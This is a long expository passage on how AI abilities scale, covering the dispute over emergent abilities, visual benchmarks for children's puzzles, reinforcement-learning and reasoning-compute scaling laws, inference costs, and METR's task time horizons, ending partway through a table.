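Sometimes the curve looks flat only because the new data are too similar to the old. According to *Teach and Grow* (2026), large experiments with demonstrations have found approximate power laws, and recording new objects and places often helped more than repeating the same conditions. *Mind to Hand* (2025) fitted its robot model's loss with a law in which each repetition of the same data helps less than the one before. A robot developer who keeps filming the same table may therefore see little improvement even when filming new objects and places could still help.

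## Why single abilities arrive unevenly

A robot model can predict movements more accurately without picking up more objects. Similarly, a language model's loss can fall smoothly while its score on one kind of task stays at chance for a long stretch and then climbs steeply, because loss averages over a huge number of predictions.

The skills theory predicts sudden jumps because it assumes a model either has a skill or lacks it. But test scoring can also make gradual progress look like a jump, and researchers have argued for years about which explanation matters more.

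### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues started the argument in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was short arithmetic, such as adding two three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost none of these problems right, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters.

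Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported cases used one of two all-or-nothing rules, which required the model either to match the whole answer exactly or to rank the right option first. When they rescored the arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct one, the jump became a steady improvement. They also made small image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them more harshly.

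Suppose, for example, that each answer is ten tokens long and that the model's loss on each token halves whenever its compute grows tenfold. At a loss of ℓ, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so if errors on different tokens are independent, it gets all ten right with probability e^(−10ℓ).

| Compute | Loss per token | One token right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% |
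| 10 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 97% | 73% |

The loss halved from each model to the next, and accuracy on single tokens rose most between the first and the second. But on a test with 200 questions, the first model would probably get none right, the second about one, the third 16 and the fourth 57. Anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that the ability appeared after the second model.

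The jump also comes later when the answer is longer. In this example, doubling the answer to twenty tokens delays the whole curve by exactly one tenfold step. Two abilities that improve at the same underlying rate can therefore seem to arrive years apart.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on correct answers often improves in small models whose accuracy is still at chance. Users also often care about all-or-nothing marking, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The remaining dispute is whether a finer score always reveals early progress, which would make the jump predictable. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that some abilities stayed at chance until the training loss fell below a threshold, even with a continuous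 score.

### Can loss predict a test score?

Later results are mixed. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which training data would produce the best larger model. Ranking datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models correctly identified the better dataset for billion-parameter models in about 80% of comparisons. On several tests, continuous scores based on the probability of the correct answer predicted better than accuracy did, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

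Predicting the score itself seems to be harder. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing results and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the setup, such as a different validation set, could change the trend completely.

The audio models that led to SODA show both outcomes in one experiment. Manakul and colleagues measured the loss of their 64 scaling-law models on held-out transcribed speech and compared it with the models' scores on a range of tests. Speech recognition errors tracked the loss closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The similarity of generated voices to the original speaker improved almost linearly as loss fell, with a correlation of 0.99. Results on the other tests varied much more.

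| Test | Score at a loss of 4.0 | Score at a loss of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real written words from invented ones | 62% | 69% |
| Grammar in written sentences | 64% | almost 70% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation of a text | 25% | 32% |
| Telling real spoken words from invented ones | 54% | 58% |
| Acoustic details of speech | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| Grammar in spoken sentences | 49.3% | 50.0% |

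HellaSwag, the text-continuation test, offers four options, so guessing scores 25%. Scores stayed at that level while the loss fell from 4.0 to 3.6, then rose to 32% as the loss fell to 3.4. According to SODA's loss formula, each of these two reductions takes roughly ten times the compute, so the first tenfold increase brought no gain and the second brought seven points. Scores kept rising at larger scale, reaching 44.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter SODA model trained from scratch.

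Manakul and colleagues conclude that loss is a reliable guide to performance, and report a rank correlation of 0.89 even for HellaSwag. But a rank correlation only measures whether two lists are in a similar order. Someone who had trained only the models with a loss above 3.6 could have calculated their losses precisely, but could not have told from the scores that a rise was coming.

On spoken grammar, where chance is 50%, none of the 64 models clearly scored above chance. Manakul and colleagues had already reached 58.6%, without a larger model or more compute, by using only the audio tokens that carry meaning and leaving out those that carry the sound of the voice. Each second of speech then took 12.5 tokens instead of 100, so the same number of tokens covered eight times as much speech. The model was worse at acoustic details, scoring 67.3% compared with 70.1%. An ability can therefore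 stay at chance because of how developers represent the data, and a curve drawn against compute alone would not show this.

### Visual tasks for young children

The gap between average progress and progress on single abilities is widest in vision. By the end of 2025, leading models could answer university-level questions about diagrams, although they could answer some of them without the image. Two benchmarks published in January 2026 tested much simpler skills.

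In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions of 22 types from the kind of material found in children's textbooks and tests of visual development. They discarded pictures that required reading or cultural knowledge. About two thirds of the questions require a written answer rather than multiple choice, so guessing adds little to a score. The table shows percentage scores on the four groups of tasks for adults, two leading models and the best open model tested.

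| Group | Typical tasks | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | find the odd one out, match a figure to its shadow | 92.3 | 46.2 | 27.3 | 23.3 |
| Tracking | follow a tangled line, solve a maze | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 16.9 |
| Spatial perception | count stacked blocks, imagine folded paper | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 20.9 |
| Patterns | continue a sequence, rotate or overlay shapes | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 29.4 |
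| All questions | | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 22.2 |

The adults were 16 people with university degrees. Eighty children, twenty each at the ages of 3, 6, 10 and 12, took a shorter version of the test during a school lesson. On that version, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, and most other models scored below the three-year-olds. The short version had 20 questions, so a 20-point gap is a difference of only four questions, and the children all came from the same school. The comparison with adults, who answered the whole test, is more reliable.

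Average scores hide large differences between tasks that look alike. On one line-following task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3%, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 scored 11.1%. Anthropic's leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored zero. On a line-connecting task, GPT-5.2 scored 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.2%. None of the leading commercial models scored more than 20.5% at counting stacked blocks, which the adults did without mistakes.

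All-or-nothing scoring could explain some of these differences. To follow a line through ten crossings, a model has to choose correctly at every one. If it chooses correctly 80% of the time, it will reach the right end in 11% of its attempts. At 90% the figure is 35%, and at 98% it is 82%. If two models differ moderately in their ability to follow a line, one could therefore score near zero and the other above 80% on the same task. A test that gave credit for each crossing would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues marked only the final answer.

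*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on similar skills, using ten tasks of 50 multiple-choice questions each. The tasks included reading clocks, assembling jigsaws, tracing paths, finding hidden shapes and counting the body parts of strange animals. GPT-5 had the best average, 67.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.5%. Most open models scored below 40%. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.3%, but there were only three of them, so this figure shows little more than that some children find the tasks easy. Tracking was again GPT-5's hardest skill, at 48%, while it scored 82% on tasks that draw on visual memory.

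Both studies suggest that making models larger hardly helps with basic vision. On BabyVision, versions of Qwen3-VL with 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters scored 14.6%, 13.1%, 17.4% and 22.2%. On KidVis, Qwen3-VL's score fell from 38.6% at 8 billion parameters to 36.3% at 30 billion, and scores for other model families barely changed with size. Wang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law Paradox" and suspect that a stronger language model applies too much reasoning to simple pictures.

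One less surprising explanation is that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 8-billion version. Another is that many of the open models did no better than guessing on the tracking tasks. HellaSwag scores were also flat near chance before they started to rise, so a flat line at that level is weak evidence of what happens further along the curve.

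### What happened to the gap

Models improved on BabyVision much faster than the results for different model sizes would have suggested. The table combines scores from the original study with later ones from developers, dated by report. *Kimi K2.6* and *Kimi K3* (2026), which describe two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, include results for its competitors. The August figures come from Qwen, Alibaba's model team.

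| Model | Reported in 2026 | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January | 49.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 14.8 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | April | 49.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | – | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | – | 88.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July | – | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | August | 28.9 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 65.7 | 85.6 |

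In the last column, models could write and run Python programs while working on a question. A program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two regions pixel by pixel or follow a line of one colour. With this help, the gap between the best model and the adults shrank from 44.4 points in January to 3.6 in July, so leading models no longer fail at these puzzles.

It is unclear whether they can now see as well as a child. Without code, the best score in the table is 65.7%, 28 points below the adults, who also had no software. But Chen and colleagues point out that people often solve such puzzles by tracing or marking the picture, and a program may do much the same job as a pencil.

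Tests of simpler perception also leave more room for improvement. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's internal benchmark for basic visual skills, the five models with published scores got between 47.2% and 59.7%, including Claude Fable 5 at 57.2%. Moonshot AI gives no human score for comparison. In November, Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% at identifying things in pictures and 71.6% at counting them. Kimi K3 scored 81.3% and 46.0% on the same tasks. It had reached 85.7% on BabyVision with code, so success on BabyVision's puzzles does not guarantee reliable counting. GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* also suggests that hard visual tasks remain.

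Some of the improvement on BabyVision may be limited to its kind of puzzle, because the questions have been public since January and developers can easily train on similar ones. Between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the BabyVision score without code rose by 36.8 points. The score rose by only 1.8 points on RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes, and by 3.0 on ERQA, which tests the visual reasoning a robot needs. Those tests had less room for improvement, especially RealWorldQA, where the older model already scored 84.1%. But a general improvement in vision would probably have raised the ERQA score, which started at 62.5%, by more than 3 points.

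### Lost detail or too many words?

Wang and colleagues suspect that the image encoder partly causes the failures. Cutting a picture into patches breaks a continuous line into pieces that the model must rejoin. KidVis pictures are at least 2,048 pixels on each side, so 14-pixel patches like LLaVA's would turn each one into more than 21,000 vectors. A model that shrinks the picture first can lose a thin line.

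Chen and colleagues put more emphasis on language. They argue that models turn what they see into words before reasoning about it, and that words can't express the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, tangled lines led from a cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each route in words, switched lines at a crossing and sent two of the objects to the wrong bins. It did better when the rule was easy to put into words, scoring 67.9% on logical patterns.

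Language can also override the picture. When KidVis showed animals with the wrong number of body parts, such as a cat with five legs, models often gave the normal number. The same reliance on background knowledge lets models answer questions about missing images, but with these animals it leads to the wrong answer.

If words were the main obstacle, a model that answers by drawing should do better. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of their questions for image generators, which had to circle the answer or trace the route on the picture. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right. All three generators scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines, the tasks for which drawing should have helped most. This shows that drawing the answer is not enough, but it doesn't rule out the language explanation, because the generators were different models from the ones that answered in words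 and their answers were marked differently.

The gains from code fit both explanations. In Moonshot AI's April results, Python raised the BabyVision scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by about 30 points. It raised their scores on MMMU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, by less than one point. Code must therefore supply something specific to the BabyVision puzzles, which could be the detail that the encoder lost or a way to follow a line without describing it.

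The Qwen results are harder to explain by a fixed limit in the design. Both models have 27 billion parameters, and Qwen says Qwen3.8 builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which is older than both. Yet the newer model more than doubled the score without using code. Enough visual information must have been reaching the language model for it to solve most of the puzzles, and the change probably came from training.

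### Testing whether examples are missing

People who caption photographs seldom mention which objects are closer or which way a chair is facing. If models lack basic visual skills because web data rarely includes such details, training on a modest number of suitable examples should help.

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with synthetic pictures in *VisionFoundry*. They gave GPT-5.2 the name of a skill, such as "depth order", and had it write a question, an answer and a description of a picture that would make the answer true. An image generator drew the picture, and Gemini 3 Pro checked that it matched. Zhou and colleagues kept 1,000 examples for each of ten skills and trained three open models on all 10,000 in a single pass. The table gives scores before and after training, in percent.

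| Test | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | MiMo-VL, 7B | Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, both pictures in a pair right | 35.3 → 42.0 | 43.3 → 57.3 | 42.7 → 46.7 |
| CV-Bench, depth and distance | 66.0 → 76.5 | 72.3 → 83.7 | 74.4 → 75.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.0 → 66.9 | 65.9 → 67.5 | 63.0 → 64.6 |
| BLINK | 48.1 → 47.9 | 58.9 → 58.7 | 34.3 → 35.5 |
| MMBench | 75.8 → 76.1 | 50.5 → 81.6 | 66.6 → 73.8 |

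The smallest model gained 10.5 points on depth and distance from 10,000 examples. This large gain supports the idea that such examples were missing. Zhou and colleagues also trained that model on random subsets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Scores generally rose with the number of examples, despite a few dips. The range is too short and the curve too uneven to tell a logarithm from a power law.

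The MMVP result depends on how the test is scored, as in the dispute over emergence. The test shows pairs of pictures that models tend to confuse. When each picture is scored separately, the smallest model improved by 4.0 points, from 64.3% to 68.3%. When a pair counts only if both answers are right, the same model improved by 6.7 points from a much lower starting score.

Some of the gains may have little to do with better perception. MiMo-VL's score on MMBench, which the synthetic data did not target, rose by 31 points. Ten thousand questions about depth and position are unlikely to have improved its other abilities that much. It more likely learned to give short answers in the expected form, which would also have raised its scores on the perception tests. The 3-billion-parameter model is better evidence of improved perception, because its MMBench score barely changed.

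Zhou and colleagues also trained one copy of that model on 4,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data, and another on 2,000 of those plus 2,000 synthetic ones. The second copy did better on the perception tests, so the content of the synthetic examples mattered as well as the extra training.

But the new skills did not spread far. None of the three models improved by more than 1.2 points on BLINK, a set of classic computer vision problems that need no special knowledge. People score 95.7% on it. When Zhou and colleagues trained separate models on one skill each, examples of depth order helped with other spatial tests but did little for finding buttons on a screen or answering university-level questions.

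Chen and colleagues saw the same limits when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 1,400 puzzles similar to those in BabyVision, rewarding correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score for completing flat patterns rose by 21.7 points, but its overall tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%, and its score for connecting lines fell from 12.3% to 3.5%. More examples might still help, since 1,400 is very few for four groups of tasks.

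Missing data therefore explains part of the weakness, the part developers can fix most easily. If each set of examples improves only a few related skills, the order in which abilities arrive will depend heavily on which gaps developers fill, and a model's average loss can't predict that.

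## Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from two inputs that the loss curves don't include. One is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards correct answers. The other is longer reasoning, in which the finished model writes out more intermediate work before it answers. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question.

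### How the two inputs work

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a trained language model and a collection of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, typically used rounds of 48 problems, with 16 attempts at each. In a common version of the method, the program gives each attempt a reward r and compares it with the rewards for the other attempts at the same problem:

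advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, without anyone having to show the model a solution.

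If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, only 15% of rounds will include a success. Learning should therefore be slow on problems that are much too hard, faster on moderately hard ones, and slow again once the model solves nearly everything, which suggests an S-shaped curve.

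Reasoning uses ordinary tokens, and each one takes another pass through the network, or about 2N operations for a model with N parameters. The extra text lets the model divide a problem into steps, check a result or start again. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen the reasoning, because longer attempts at hard problems succeed more often. A developer can counteract this by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, with such a penalty, the model first reasoned longer on some tests, then solved problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again as it improved further.

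### What a tenfold increase bought

OpenAI published the best-known early charts of both curves with o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against the logarithm of compute. One chart varies the compute used for training and the other the compute used for answering, and in both the points lie close to a straight line. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, worked out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that each axis covers about a hundredfold range of compute. He also examined a later chart that continues the training curve to o3, the next model.

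Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training axis must show compute for reinforcement learning alone, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with unfinished pretraining.

The last row of the table comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that models received as text. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two scores for o3. Willison (2024) quotes ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet as saying that the higher score took 172 times as much compute as the lower one.

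| Input | Increase | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, o1 on AIME | 100 times | 20% → 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 on AIME | 100 times | 33% → 66% | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 to o3 on AIME | 10,000 times | 26% → 88% | 15.5 |
| Majority vote of 64 attempts, o1 on AIME | 64 times | 74.4% → 83.3% | 4.9 |
| More compute for answering, o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 172 times | 75.7% → 87.5% | 5.3 |

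The o1 charts show no ceiling below 100%, but the line for reasoning rises 30 points per tenfold increase and would pass 100% within one more. The gains in the last two rows are much smaller. They start from scores of about 75%, where an S-shaped curve would already be flattening, but they also involve different methods or a different test. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model's score on that newer test typically levels off as its reasoning time increases.

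A straight line on such a chart is also weak evidence of good reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, compares o1 with an experiment that ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of problems solved also rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute between about 20% and 80%.

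### The S-shaped law

Khatri and colleagues measured the training curve with known amounts of compute. They used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. After the first 1,500 hours or so of a run, when the score rises quickly, the share of held-out problems the model solves follows

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. This is the S-shaped curve in log C, raised to start at R₀ instead of zero.

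In the largest run, which took 100,000 chip-hours, the researchers fitted the S-curve to the first half of the run and used it to predict the second. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645 and a B of 1.70, and the measured scores followed the prediction closely. A power law fitted to the same first half gave a ceiling of 1.0. When the fit began at 5,000 chip-hours instead of 1,500, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

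With a B of 1.70, a model has made 2% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, half at C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid. Nearly all the improvement comes within two tenfold increases in compute, and further compute adds almost nothing. OpenAI's curve is much flatter. If scores on the AIME can range from 0 to 100%, Ord's readings imply a B of only about 0.3, and going from 2% to 98% of the gain would take about eleven tenfold increases.

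The difference may come from the training problems. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems, while OpenAI probably used a larger and more varied collection. If easy and hard problems follow steep S-curves with different midpoints, the average of those curves is longer and straighter.

### What moves the ceiling

A change in the training method can raise the model's performance ceiling or help the model reach the same ceiling sooner. Khatri and colleagues tested many changes to their basic method.

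| Change | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for the training loss | much higher ceiling |
| A limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each round | slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | much higher ceiling |
| Generating new attempts continuously while training updates the model | faster, similar ceiling |
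| A different way of scaling the rewards | little change |

The larger model, a mixture of experts, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score using one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Because of the slower starts shown in the table, a developer who compares methods only in short runs may choose one that ends up worse.

The division between ceiling and speed is less clear than it appears in the table. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time. Most reversals hardly changed the ceiling, and with the 8-billion-parameter model even the more precise arithmetic made little difference. Some of the lower ceilings in the first experiments therefore reflected numerical or other faults in the method that several different changes could fix. Ceilings also differed by up to about 0.02 across three identical runs,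 so differences smaller than that mean little.

### Later tests of the law

Studies of this kind of training use different formulas. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that the error rate fell as a power law in compute. The exponent grew with model size, but only a little beyond 32 billion parameters. Meta reports that Muse Spark's success on its training problems rose with the logarithm of the number of training steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies Khatri and colleagues' formula to a system that learns to prove theorems.

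These formulas are hard to tell apart over a short range. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted an S-curve and a logarithmic line to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model. Both formulas fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. On a logarithmic scale, doubling compute is less than a third of a tenfold increase, so the first model may not have reached the point where it would level off. Predictions were much less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

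The returns also depend on what the model learned before reinforcement learning began. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small models that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a fixed number of points to a model's score until the score began to level off. Models with a lower pretraining loss reached higher scores, and models that had trained on more games gained more points per step. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern.

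This dependence makes sense if reinforcement learning largely strengthens methods the model can already use. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to 240 questions before and after training, and found that the average number of different methods in up to 16 attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On mathematics tests, the trained models usually solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. The exceptions included BoxNet, a planning task, where success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Shen and colleagues found that training on easy chess puzzles mostly reinforced moves the model already preferred, while training on hard puzzles also brought out correct moves that had been very improbable and strengthened some wrong moves.

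Repeating training data does far less harm in reinforcement learning than in training on images. Tan and colleagues saw no significant harm from using each problem up to 25 times, though using each one 100 times caused overfitting. The model writes new attempts on every pass, so repeating a problem still produces new training text.

### What logarithmic gains cost

Altman treats logarithmic returns as a reason to keep investing, but Ord thinks they will soon make further gains unaffordable. Ord's argument starts from the o1 charts, where the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute through reinforcement learning as through longer reasoning. Matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in reasoning compute therefore takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

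This was affordable while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. If it grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total compute rises only from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord took an xAI chart to suggest that Grok 4 had reached equality by July 2025. He also estimates that a gain as large as that between successive GPT generations would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute, which no developer could afford.

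Longer reasoning would then be the main way left to turn compute into better results, and its cost recurs with every use. In the Forethought essay, Ord put the cost of o3's best ARC-AGI-1 result at about $3,000 a task, for puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3. If costs fell fourfold a year, reaching $3 would take about five years. The cost of a comparable score actually fell about 390-fold in one year, from a revised estimate of $4,500 a task to about $12 with GPT-5.2, largely because the newer model made fewer parallel attempts.

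Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, in reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the price fell only about threefold. The reply also points out that Ord's slope for reinforcement learning is based on a few points from charts without numbers, and that better methods can change it. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of an older method.

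Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They attribute about threefold of this yearly fall to better algorithms. On the steep part of o1's reasoning curve, a five- to tenfold price cut each year would add 21 to 30 points a year at constant spending. But the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers used larger models and longer reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

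Ord is therefore right that the newest abilities are expensive when they first appear, but their price soon falls. Whether the initial price matters also depends on what a person would charge for the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests measuring a model's cost as a fraction of that charge. By that measure, a model that costs ten times as much to run on a task that takes a person ten times as long is just as economical.

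It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from longer reasoning. Ord believes longer reasoning accounted for most of the improvement in the first reasoning models, but Epoch AI researchers, whom Ord cites, attribute about half to the training itself. The more of the gain comes from training, the less users must pay for it again with each question.

### Reasoning about images

Reasoning raised OpenAI's scores on image tests less than its scores in mathematics. From GPT-4o to o1, accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 9.3% to 74.4%. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 78.2% on MMMU and from 63.8% to 73.9% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. The image scores had less room to rise, and both image tests require knowledge and calculation as well as sight.

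Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects in *Look Light, Think Heavy* by asking models to answer image questions either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average change in score when models reasoned first.

| Task | Change |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1% |
| Reasoning across several images | +4.9% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Questions that require outside knowledge | −3.3% |
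| Locating an object | −4.6% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |

The models in this comparison, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, are well behind current ones, but the pattern fits what models do as they reason. Jin and colleagues found that reasoning models questioned their own logic most often in the middle of an answer, but reconsidered the picture less and less as the answer went on. When the researchers hid essential parts of a picture, the models expressed more doubt but seldom declined to answer.

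*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) calls this problem "visual forgetting" and reports that it can cause mistakes on basic visual questions. Training that keeps the reasoning tied to visual evidence reduced the forgetting. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) found that reasoning also shifts a model's attention towards irrelevant parts of the image, and that models attended more to the relevant parts when they answered correctly.

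Some newer models, beginning with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can crop or enlarge parts of an image while they reason. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the encoder turns the result into new vectors, which are added to the sequence. An encoder like LLaVA-1.5's divides a 336 × 336-pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches. When a 2,048-pixel-wide image is shrunk to that size, each patch covers a square about 85 pixels wide in the original. If the model crops a 512-pixel-wide region and resizes it to fit the grid, each patch covers a square about 21 pixels wide, but the model has another 576 vectors to process.

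Access to Python raised scores on BabyVision by about 30 points. This suggests how much such tools can help, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from cropping or zooming alone.

*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), however, attributes many of its model's failures to missing knowledge and weak perception, and argues that processing an image again is unlikely to recover what the model could not perceive the first time. Enlarging an image can restore detail lost when it was shrunk, but it can't help an encoder that never learned to tell two similar textures apart.

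## How fast abilities have grown by calendar date

Most people who call AI progress exponential are thinking of a graph of ability against calendar date. Such a graph combines the effects of more training compute, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better methods.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In March 2025, the leading models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks by November 2026. It also reports that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year.

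### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for writing and running code, then attempts each task six times. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

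ln [P / (1 − P)] = β · log₂ (h / t)

P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets the steepness. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and P is 50%.

In METR's original set of tasks, β averaged about 0.6. At that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes, so the horizon for 80% success is roughly a fifth of the horizon for 50%.

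The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault. The human testers start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new freelancer than for someone who knows the project.

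Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task.

### From minutes to more than a day

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table shows five of the models.

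| Model | Released | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
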